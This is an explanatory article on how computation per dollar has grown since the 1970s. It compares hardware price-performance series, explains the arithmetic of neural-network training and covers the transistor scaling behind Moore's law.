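# Compute per Dollar and AI Progress: How Cheaper Chips and Better Algorithms Have Driven Each Other Since the 1970s

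## What is compute per dollar, and how does it make AI better?

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. Compute per dollar, or price-performance, is how much of it one dollar buys. Since the 1970s it has grown roughly tenfold every four to eight years, depending on the period and the measure. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the systems behind today's chatbots learn by doing arithmetic, in quantities that nobody could have paid for in 1975. AI has also improved because developers have raised their budgets enormously and researchers have found methods that need less arithmetic for the same result.

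### Speed, price and what a dollar means

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differs from kilometres. Even specialists can confuse the two. A footnote in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by the research group Epoch AI, defines FLOP as operations per second, while the surrounding text uses it for an amount.

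*GATE* also provides a benchmark. Nvidia's H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. It costs about $30,000 and does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion operations per second), or about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Over a year of running, it does about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of its price. Researchers quote compute per dollar both ways, as speed and as total calculation.

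That 10¹⁵ is a peak, the most the circuits could do if they were never idle. Manufacturers have some freedom in stating it. Nvidia's specification sheet gives the H100 nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but this holds only if the data contain zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The chapter *All About Rooflines* in *How To Scale Your Model* (Jacob Austin and colleagues, 2025), an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, halves that figure. According to the same chapter, H100s usually reach 80–85% of the claimed peak. Whole training runs achieve much less. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) cites a highly tuned training program, Megatron, that got 30% of peak from its GPUs. Most long-run series still compare peak speeds, because those are what specification sheets list. The trend in peak speed matches the trend in useful speed only if the achieved fraction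 stays about the same from one chip generation to the next, which is not guaranteed.

A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Google's TPU v5e, a chip built for neural networks, does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses only 32-bit speeds, which makes old and new chips comparable but understates what new ones do in practice, since AI training now typically uses fewer bits. Epoch AI instead multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no gain.

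Compute per dollar also depends on which price is used. Epoch AI counts only the purchase price of the chip, not electricity, cooling or buildings. For Nvidia's H100, that price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design accelerators largely for their own data centres, so for their chips Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes those chips look cheaper relative to Nvidia's.

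Many developers rent instead. Rental prices are quoted in dollars per GPU-hour, the unit used in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which describes price indexes for three Nvidia chips. Rent covers running costs and the owner's profit, and it moves with demand, so it can rise while chips become better value to buy, as it has recently. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group's fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of that rise may come from a change in which GPUs were listed, since the newest group ranges from a gaming card to top data-centre chips.

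Compute per dollar can be measured in nominal dollars, which are the prices paid at the time, or in inflation-adjusted dollars, which have the same buying power in every year. Our World in Data adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices. No good price index exists for AI equipment, and consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. The choice hardly matters over a few years. Epoch AI finds that compute per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 in inflation-adjusted dollars and 45% in nominal ones. Over fifty years, the same gap would compound to a factor of about four.

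### Converting between growth rates

Sources report the same growth in different ways, as a percentage per year, as a doubling time or as a tenfold time. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year multiplies by 1 + *g*, so

doubling time = log 2 ÷ log(1 + *g*)

tenfold time = log 10 ÷ log(1 + *g*)

Growth of 49% a year means multiplying by 1.49 each year. The base-ten logarithm of 1.49 is 0.173, and that of 2 is 0.301. Dividing 0.301 by 0.173 gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, and dividing 1 by 0.173 gives a tenfold time of 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also lists the 0.17, as "orders of magnitude per year", where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The tenfold time is always about 3.32 times the doubling time, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.32 doublings.

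| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 78% | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Epoch AI fitted its estimate of 49% growth a year to twelve quarters of chip sales, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take between 4.5 and 7.5 years, which is longer than the three years the data cover. Converting the estimate into a single tenfold time can therefore make it look more certain than it is.

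### What training a neural network involves

A neural network is a series of layers containing many adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers in each list by parameters, adds up the products, makes some small further adjustments and passes the results on. The last layer produces a prediction, usually of the next token.

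During training, the computer compares this prediction with the token that actually came next. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the network can run it without repeating the training. Running the network is called inference, and it uses compute every time.

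Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The inputs for many tokens form the rows of one table, and the parameters form the columns of another. Matrix multiplication pairs every row with every column, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. With *B* tokens, *D* inputs for each and *F* outputs, it takes *B* × *D* × *F* multiplications and almost as many additions, so roughly 2*BDF* FLOP. (For 2 tokens, 3 inputs and 4 outputs, that is 24 multiplications and 16 additions.) For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more, one to compute the corrections to the parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer.

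From this, the textbook's chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 going forward and 4 going back. The rule applies to transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once.

The AI developer Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens in the main phase, and the model uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that phase. One H100 would need more than a century at peak speed, or about 350 years at 30% of peak. Ten thousand H100s running at 30% of peak would need about two weeks if they shared the work perfectly.

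Processors can share a multiplication because each entry in the result table depends only on its own row and column, not on the other entries. Thousands of small processors inside a chip can therefore each fill in a patch of the table. Whole chips can share work too. Each chip can hold a copy of the network and process part of the batch, after which the chips pool their corrections. Two chips can also split one multiplication. Each takes half of the columns of the first table and the matching half of the rows of the second, and then they swap their partial sums and add them. The swap takes time, and in an example in *How To Scale Your Model*, the calculation takes longer than the swap only if the dimension along which the chips split the tables exceeds about 8,755. Some steps can't be split up and run at the same time, because layers have to run in order and each round of nudges has to wait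 for the one before.

Matrix multiplication also suits chips because it reuses the numbers it fetches from memory. A TPU v5e has to do about 240 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its matrix circuits busy. A matrix multiplication reaches that ratio when the batch has more than about 240 tokens. Multiplying two single lists takes half an operation per byte however long the lists are, which is far too few to keep most chips busy. This is why training runs fall so short of peak speed. When Ivanov and colleagues timed one layer of the language model BERT in a standard software package, matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of the operations took the remaining 39%, mostly because the chip was moving data.

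### From dollars to better AI

More training compute lets a developer train a bigger network on more data, and performance then improves in a fairly predictable way. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Better methods improve performance too, and the convenient way to count them is as savings. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the old test score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Putting the pieces together gives

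**effective compute = dollars spent × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) expresses the effective compute of the largest training run of the day as the product of spending, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer spends $1 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁴ FLOP, and uses methods whose efficiency is set at 1. Some years later, the budget is $2 million, a dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and new methods need half the compute for the same result. The developer now has 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ with the old methods. Each factor has doubled, so effective compute has risen eightfold. If those doublings took two years, effective compute doubled three times in that period, or once every eight months.

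Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted this way in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, where they estimated how much more compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to match the results of 2018 through scaling alone. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency and got a 7.5-million-fold increase, an estimate they called speculative.

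Cheaper chips and better algorithms together give AI users either the same performance for less money or more performance for the same money. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, chips would account for a factor of four in that two-hundredfold drop. Better algorithms supplied much of the rest, but probably not all of it, because cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's speed also cut the cost.

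The identity can miss gains from using more of a chip's capacity. If compute per dollar means peak speed per dollar, a developer who goes from 20% of peak to 30% gets 50% more computation for the same money, but no factor includes that gain unless it is counted under algorithms. Hernandez and Brown left out such gains, along with those from shorter number formats. The identity also omits data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists beside compute and algorithms as a driver of progress.

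As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, algorithmic efficiency can only be defined relative to a chosen measure and level of performance, and a method may save a great deal of compute at one level and little at another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the term "effective compute" differently, to mean the research labour that AI systems supply when they run, which concerns inference rather than training.

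### Two directions of influence

The factors in the identity affect one another, although it treats them as separate quantities. Cheaper compute helps researchers find algorithms because they test ideas by training networks, and lower prices let them run more tests on the same budget. It also makes some algorithms worth using that would bring little benefit with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute may explain most of the algorithmic progress that researchers have measured in language models.

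Algorithms affect chips in turn, because successful algorithms increase demand for them. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Algorithms also shape chip design. Nvidia's tensor cores and Google's TPUs are circuits for matrix multiplication, the operation that neural networks use most. They sped it up so much that the remaining operations became the bottleneck Ivanov and colleagues measured in BERT. The team then rewrote the software to move less data and trained the whole model 1.19 times as fast on the same chips.

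## How fast has compute per dollar grown since the 1970s?

By the best available measurements, compute per dollar has grown roughly tenfold every five years since the mid-1970s. No single series covers the whole period, so this figure joins successive series, and the pace was very uneven. A tenfold gain would have taken more than ten years at the 1975–1985 rate, but three years at the 1985–1995 rate. For the 2010s, published estimates range from about seven to sixteen years, mostly because researchers counted different things.

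### From pencil and paper to the PC

The economist William Nordhaus built the longest careful series. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he gathered prices and performance figures for 107 devices and found that compute per dollar grew 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or tenfold every 5.3 years.

Comparing a machine from the 1940s with a PC takes some ingenuity, because the old machine could do little besides arithmetic. Nordhaus relied partly on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had collected data on early computers and measured their power by the information they delivered per second:

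power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The denominator is the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication. If an addition takes 1 microsecond and a multiplication takes 5, the average is 1.5 microseconds. The numerator is the information in each operation, which rises with word length (the number of bits the machine handles at once) and, very slowly, with memory size.

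Moravec's formula leaves out most of what people buy a PC for. For recent machines, Nordhaus therefore used benchmarks, which are standard programs that testers time, and chained the different measures into one index. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he extended the work to 253 devices and tested whether the chaining had introduced errors. To check, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell PC. By Moravec's formula, the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper. The chained index put it at 410 billion, which is close for a comparison across so large a range.

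The cost side of the series is the cost of using a whole computer, including interest, depreciation and running costs, for 2,000 hours a year. Nordhaus fitted a separate rate to each decade. He stated the rates in natural logarithms, so that "74% a year" means multiplying by *e*^0.74, or about 2.1. Converted to tenfold times, they are:

| Period | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 5.1 |
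| 1955–1965 | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 3.8 |

From 1969 to 2005, compute per dollar grew tenfold about every 4.5 years. Nordhaus could not explain the slow stretch. Over roughly the same period, the US government's price index for computers fell 23% a year relative to general prices, compared with 51% for Nordhaus's index (both in natural logarithms). One reason for the gap is that government statisticians adjusted for a computer's components, while Nordhaus measured how fast it finished a task.

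*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared the 2001 series with three others. In all four, compute per dollar took 3.5 to 4 years to grow tenfold after 1990, and AI Impacts concluded that it had grown tenfold every four years for a quarter of a century. For the whole period since the 1940s, the estimated growth rate depended on how computation was measured. One of the four studies, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, used the same collection of computers for two estimates and found that tenfold growth took 5.6 years when counting instructions of all kinds and 7.7 years when counting FLOP.

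The agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of them rest largely on Moravec's data, and AI Impacts considered a third, a Wikipedia list, dubious. Sandberg and Bostrom used John McCallum's collection, which Nordhaus also used for the 2007 revision.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a simpler rule, that computers become ten times cheaper every five years and have done so since Konrad Zuse built a program-controlled computer in Berlin in 1941. Malinga (2022), in *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI*, reported the rule from a conference speech. It agrees well with Nordhaus as a long-run average but is less accurate over short periods. It implies a hundredfold gain from 2012 to 2022, while the GPU data for those years show a gain of between sixfold and twentyfold.

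### Ordinary processors slow down

Until the 2000s, these series mostly tracked central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 using an industry-standard set of benchmarks. They found that compute per dollar for CPUs grew at a rate of tenfold every 5 years or so from 2000 to 2005, and tenfold every 11 years from 2005 to 2015. After 2015, the average rate was so low that a tenfold gain would take some 70 years, and on one of their four benchmarks the cost of computation rose.

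They also applied their method to GPUs, using Epoch AI's data. GPU compute per dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every 7 years from 2006 to 2015 and tenfold every 12 years from 2015 to 2022 (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 20 years). Their tables list these rates as 14% and 8% a year, but those figures are base-ten logarithms, equivalent to annual growth of 39% and 21%. Over the 17 years from 2005, the CPU and GPU rates compound to about tenfold and a hundredfold growth, respectively, so the long trend would have slowed much more for anyone who stayed with CPUs.

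AI Impacts had already looked at GPUs in 2017 and found slow progress, with peak 32-bit speed per dollar on the best-value chips growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. As a cross-check, the group used old copies of a web page where the testing firm Passmark ranked GPUs by benchmark score per dollar, and found tenfold growth every 12 years. Some sources gave speeds in "FLOPS" without saying how they were measured, and many chips had no clear launch price. AI Impacts warned that mistakes probably remained, and that they would tend to be ones that gave believable answers.

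In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Compute per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew tenfold every 8.17 years. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI did not conclude that AI chips improve faster, because the difference was within the margin of error and AI laboratories may have moved from middling GPUs to better ones as their budgets grew.

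Epoch AI also looked separately at the best-value GPU of each month. These GPUs improved more slowly, taking 9.8 years to improve tenfold (interval 8.5 to 11.7 years). That interval overlaps the fast end of the range AI Impacts had found for the best-value chips of 2011 to 2017, so the two organizations' findings differ less than their headline numbers do.

### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

All these studies treat a chip as one data point, however many people bought it. In 2026, Epoch AI used sales estimates for 24 AI chips to ask what the average dollar had bought in each quarter:

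performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

This is the same as averaging the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending. If buyers spend $1 billion on a chip that scores 1 and $3 billion on a chip that scores 2, the average is 1.75.

Performance here is peak speed multiplied by bits per number, Epoch AI's usual measure, so the unit is bit-operations. A shorter number format counts as progress only if speed rises by a larger factor than the bits fall, which occasionally happens.

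On this measure, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is the 49% a year mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI's dashboard still showed in November 2026.

Growth was uneven over these three years. Compute per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, whose prices barely moved. It then roughly doubled each year after Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, made up almost 80% of spending. Because of this uneven timing, comparing only the first and last quarters gives an estimate of 40% a year instead of 49%.

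Google's TPU v6e offers the most performance per dollar in the data, 5.9 times as much as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Part of that gap comes from Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google paid to have them made and Nvidia's chips at what customers paid.

The mismatch distorts the comparison between chips more than the trend. If the calculation included only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200 and Blackwell chips, the average would have risen about 2.8-fold between the first and last quarters, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise for all chips.

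### Why the estimates disagree

Number format probably matters most. Nearly all the GPU studies up to 2022 used 32-bit speeds, while Nvidia was focusing on circuits for shorter numbers. In a later comment on *Trends in GPU price performance*, the forum version of the 470-GPU study, a co-author wrote that 32-bit speed was the wrong measure for modern machine learning. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit on tensor cores made chips about ten times as fast, on top of the normal trend. A tenfold gain equals eight years of progress at the 2022 rate, and the 32-bit series leave it out. Coyle and Hampton's measure therefore probably explains part of the slowdown they found in GPUs after 2015, since Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017.

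The opposite choice is to rate every chip at its fastest format. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates the same data-centre GPUs both ways. The price of a given speed fell 30% a year at 16 bits and 41% a year at each chip's shortest format. A 30% fall in price means 43% more compute per dollar, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43. At these rates, compute per dollar grows tenfold in 6.5 and 4.4 years, respectively. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows a similar gap for the large clusters of chips that AI companies build. Their performance per dollar of hardware grew 36% a year at 16 bits and 51% a year at the fastest format.

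Which rate is right depends on whether shorter number formats do the same job. Where they do, developers get the faster rate. But the gain can't continue for long, because a 4-bit format has little left to cut. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. The paper calculates that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Huang's law also covers only speed, which can rise faster than compute per dollar. In the paper's data, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU grew 69% a year from 2007 to 2025, while its launch price grew 23% a year. Compute per dollar therefore grew about 37% a year (1.69 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.37), before adjusting for inflation.

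Estimates of compute per dollar also depend on whether the sample contains gaming cards or data-centre chips. In 2023, according to figures in the comments on the forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card did about 82 × 10¹² 32-bit operations per second and cost $1,600. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip did at most 67 × 10¹² and cost about $30,600. The gaming card offered more than 20 times as much 32-bit compute per dollar, yet AI companies were spending billions of dollars on H100s for features that peak 32-bit speed doesn't measure, such as tensor cores, more memory and fast links between chips.

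Compute per dollar can grow at a different rate for the best chip on sale than for the average purchase. No chip in Epoch AI's sales data offered more compute per dollar than the TPU v6e, which first appears there in the third quarter of 2024. A series that tracked only the best value would therefore be flat from then until the end of 2025, the period when the average purchase improved fastest.

Benchmarks and peak speeds also give different growth rates, as do different benchmarks. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 PCs, sold over eleven months. Performance per dollar grew 38% a year on one and 24% on the other, and the testers could not explain the difference. For CPUs from 2000 to 2005, Coyle and Hampton found a tenfold time of 4 years when they measured how many whole-number tasks a machine finished in a given time, and 9 years when they measured how fast it finished one.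 AI training resembles the many-task case because the work can be divided among chips.

Finally, chips have to move data as well as do arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of data Nvidia's best GPUs can move to and from their main memory each second, per dollar, grew by less than 6% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain would take about 42 years. Programs that spend much of their time waiting for data have therefore gained far less from newer chips than any of the FLOP-based series implies.

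| Series | Years | What it counts | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | Whole computers, mixed tests | 5.3 |
| Nordhaus | 1969–2005 | Whole computers, mixed tests | 4.5 |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Best-value GPUs, 32-bit peak | 10–16 |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs, 32-bit peak | 8.2 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | GPUs, 32-bit peak | 12 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia's best data-centre GPU each year, 16-bit peak, nominal dollars | 7.2 |
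| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2019–2025 | AI supercomputers, 16-bit peak | 7.5 |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Average purchase, adjusted for number format | 5.8 |

### Fifty years of compounding

Over half a century, a difference of a few years in the tenfold time greatly changes the total growth. If compute per dollar grows tenfold every four years, fifty years brings 12.5 tenfold gains, or a factor of about 3 trillion. At tenfold every five years, the factor is 10 billion. At the 8.17 years estimated from the 470 GPUs, it is about 1.3 million.

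Each dollar spent on an H100 today buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP over a year of running. The same calculation would have cost $3 trillion, $10 billion or $1.3 million in 1975, in today's money, depending on which of the three rates is projected backwards. Nobody could have paid the highest price, but a well-funded laboratory might have paid the lowest, in which case the history of AI would need a different explanation.

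None of the three rates held for all fifty years, so it is better to combine measurements from different periods. Nordhaus's rates imply that compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 6 million from 1975 to 2005. Coyle and Hampton's GPU rates add a factor of 27 from 2005 to 2015 and nearly 4 from 2015 to 2022. Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year adds a factor of a little over 3 from 2022 to 2025. Multiplied together, these factors give growth of about 2 billion times, or tenfold every 5.4 years. Including the tenfold gain from the move to 16-bit tensor cores raises the total to 20 billion times, or tenfold every 4.8 years.

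This calculation is rough because it combines figures for whole computers with figures for bare chips and leaves out any immediate saving when users moved from CPUs to GPUs. Still, the result is within a factor of about five of Schmidhuber's 10 billion, and more than a thousand times what the 2022 GPU rate alone would give.

### Is growth faster than exponential?

In exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long argued that the doubling time for computing has been shrinking. His best-known evidence is a chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, of the calculations per second that $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upwards.

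Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the idea statistically. They took six long series, including calculations per second and calculations per second per dollar, and kept only the record-setting machines. A simple exponential did not fit any of the six. Kurzweil's curve did, but two ordinary exponentials with one change in growth rate between them fitted about as well, and there was not enough data to tell which description was better.

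The difference matters for prediction, because a single change of pace in the past gives no reason to expect another. An obvious candidate for such a change is the sharp break in the trend that Nordhaus dated to about 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues also used data from a 2006 collection, which ends before most of the slowdown in CPUs.

Defenders reply that short periods mislead. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes each technology as following an S-shaped curve, with growth that starts slow, speeds up, then slows again, while the long-term trend continues as new technologies replace old ones. The forum post on super-exponential growth made the same argument in 2023 against estimates like Epoch AI's, which it said captured only the flattening of the GPU era. The post estimated that the doubling time was then 0.93 years and falling.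 It projected that compute per dollar would grow about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with an estimated tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

The switch from CPUs to GPUs did not restore the earlier pace of growth, though the argument has some force because GPUs did take over just as CPUs stalled. In the joined series, compute per dollar grew about 700,000-fold from 1985 to 2005 and about 3,000-fold from 2005 to 2025, even counting the gain from 16-bit tensor cores. Adding another tenfold for the switch would still leave the later gain far short of the earlier one. A reader of the post found a similar slowdown in Wikipedia's list of record prices, where the first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the next nine, and the one after that eleven.

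The post's forecast has also been too high so far. Its doubling time of 0.93 years implies that compute per dollar would grow nearly eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, but the average purchase improved 2.5-fold. If growth of 49% a year continues, the gain from 2023 to 2030 will be about sixteenfold. The defenders' best recent evidence is that compute per dollar has roughly doubled each year since mid-2024, but it hardly grew in the year and a half before that, and the recent gains came from buyers switching to a single new generation of chips.

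## Why did chips keep getting cheaper, and how much research did that take?

Chips got cheaper mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the tiny electrical switches that chips compute with. Until about 2005, smaller transistors cost less, switched faster and used less power. After that, shrinking them no longer saved enough power for chips to keep running faster, so chipmakers began putting many processors on one chip. By the best-known estimate, keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

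### More transistors on every wafer

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut up. They print each layer of the circuits with light, so the cost of processing a wafer depends much more on its area than on the number of transistors. The economist Kenneth Flamm therefore splits the cost of a transistor into two factors in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020):

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × silicon area per transistor

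Each new generation of equipment cut the width of the smallest printable feature by about 30%, so a transistor needed about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The newer equipment cost more to run, but manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. Over the long run the cost per area stayed almost constant, so the cost of a transistor roughly halved with each generation. Until the mid-1990s a generation lasted about three years, so the cost fell by 21% a year. Generations then shortened to two years, and the cost fell by almost 30% a year.

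In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild, predicted that chip components would keep getting cheaper. Moore reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is also likelier to contain a defect, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. Moore also expected the cost per component to fall tenfold in five years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had drawn a line through only five data points.

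Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the sources of this growth. The most complex chips had about 65,000 times as many components as in 1959. Chips had 20 times the area, and finer lines fit 32 times as many components into the same space, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less space between components. Little wasted space was left, so Moore predicted that doubling would slow to about once every two years by 1980. People now call this revised rate Moore's law.

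Cheaper transistors alone can't explain how fast compute per dollar grew. When the cost of a transistor halves every two or three years, a dollar buys ten times as many after 7 to 10 years. Nordhaus estimated that compute per dollar grew tenfold every 3.1 years from 1985 to 1995, so each transistor must also have been doing more computation.

### Smaller transistors were also faster

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They considered shrinking every dimension of a transistor and lowering its voltage by the same factor, which is about 1.4 for one generation. The current then also falls by a factor of 1.4, and since power is voltage times current, each transistor uses half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. The smaller transistor also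 switches 1.4 times as fast.

A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, without running hotter. Together, they can perform 2.8 times as many switching operations per second. The team checked the rule by building transistors in two sizes, with gate insulators (the thin layer under the control electrode) that differed fivefold in thickness. After rescaling, the currents and voltages measured in the two sizes matched closely.

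If the chip's price also stays the same, a 2.8-fold gain per generation increases compute per dollar tenfold in 6.6 years when generations last three years, and in 4.4 years when they last two. Actual growth was faster, partly because designers raised clock speeds by more than Dennard scaling allowed. They did this by dividing the processor's work into smaller steps, so that each clock tick could be shorter. A tick lasted 60–90 basic switching delays in the late 1980s and 12–25 by 2003–2004, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

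Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the older i486 would have been with the same transistors, but it used 23 times as much power. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues at Stanford, Intel and IBM, puts the rise in power per area since the mid-1980s at thirtyfold, whereas Dennard's rule implied no rise.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

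By the early 2000s, the fastest processors used close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling. Around the same time, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much.

The obstacle was leakage. A transistor that is switched off blocks electrons with an energy barrier, but heat gives a few of them enough energy to cross it. To run a transistor quickly at a lower voltage, engineers also have to lower its threshold, the voltage at which it switches on, and that lowers the barrier. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten. At the traditional threshold of around 800 millivolts, the leakage was too small to matter, but at 300 millivolts it would be 100,000 times as large. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the electrons' spread of energies depends on temperature. Dennard and colleagues had pointed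 out in 1974 that this property would not scale.

The energy that a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance still falls by 1.4 with each generation. If the voltage no longer falls, the arithmetic becomes much less favourable:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays fixed |
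|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the same area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Possible switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power with everything at full speed | unchanged | × 2 |
| Switching operations at unchanged power | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |

If each two-year generation brings a 1.4-fold gain, tenfold growth takes 13 years, which is close to the 11 years that Coyle and Hampton measured for CPUs from 2005 to 2015.

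The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted as transistors were added. Transistor counts still kept rising after 2005, but designers gave up on faster clocks to avoid the heat. Clock speeds had grown about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, and the National Research Council expected them to at most double per decade afterwards.

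Chipmakers still had to decide how to use the extra transistors. Doubling the hardware in a single processor made it only about 50% faster. Two separate processors can do twice as much as one if the work can be divided between them. They can also save power. In Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, power use rose in proportion to speed^1.73, so two processors at half speed would together use only about 60% as much power as one at full speed. In 2005, Intel began putting multiple processors, called cores, on its desktop chips.

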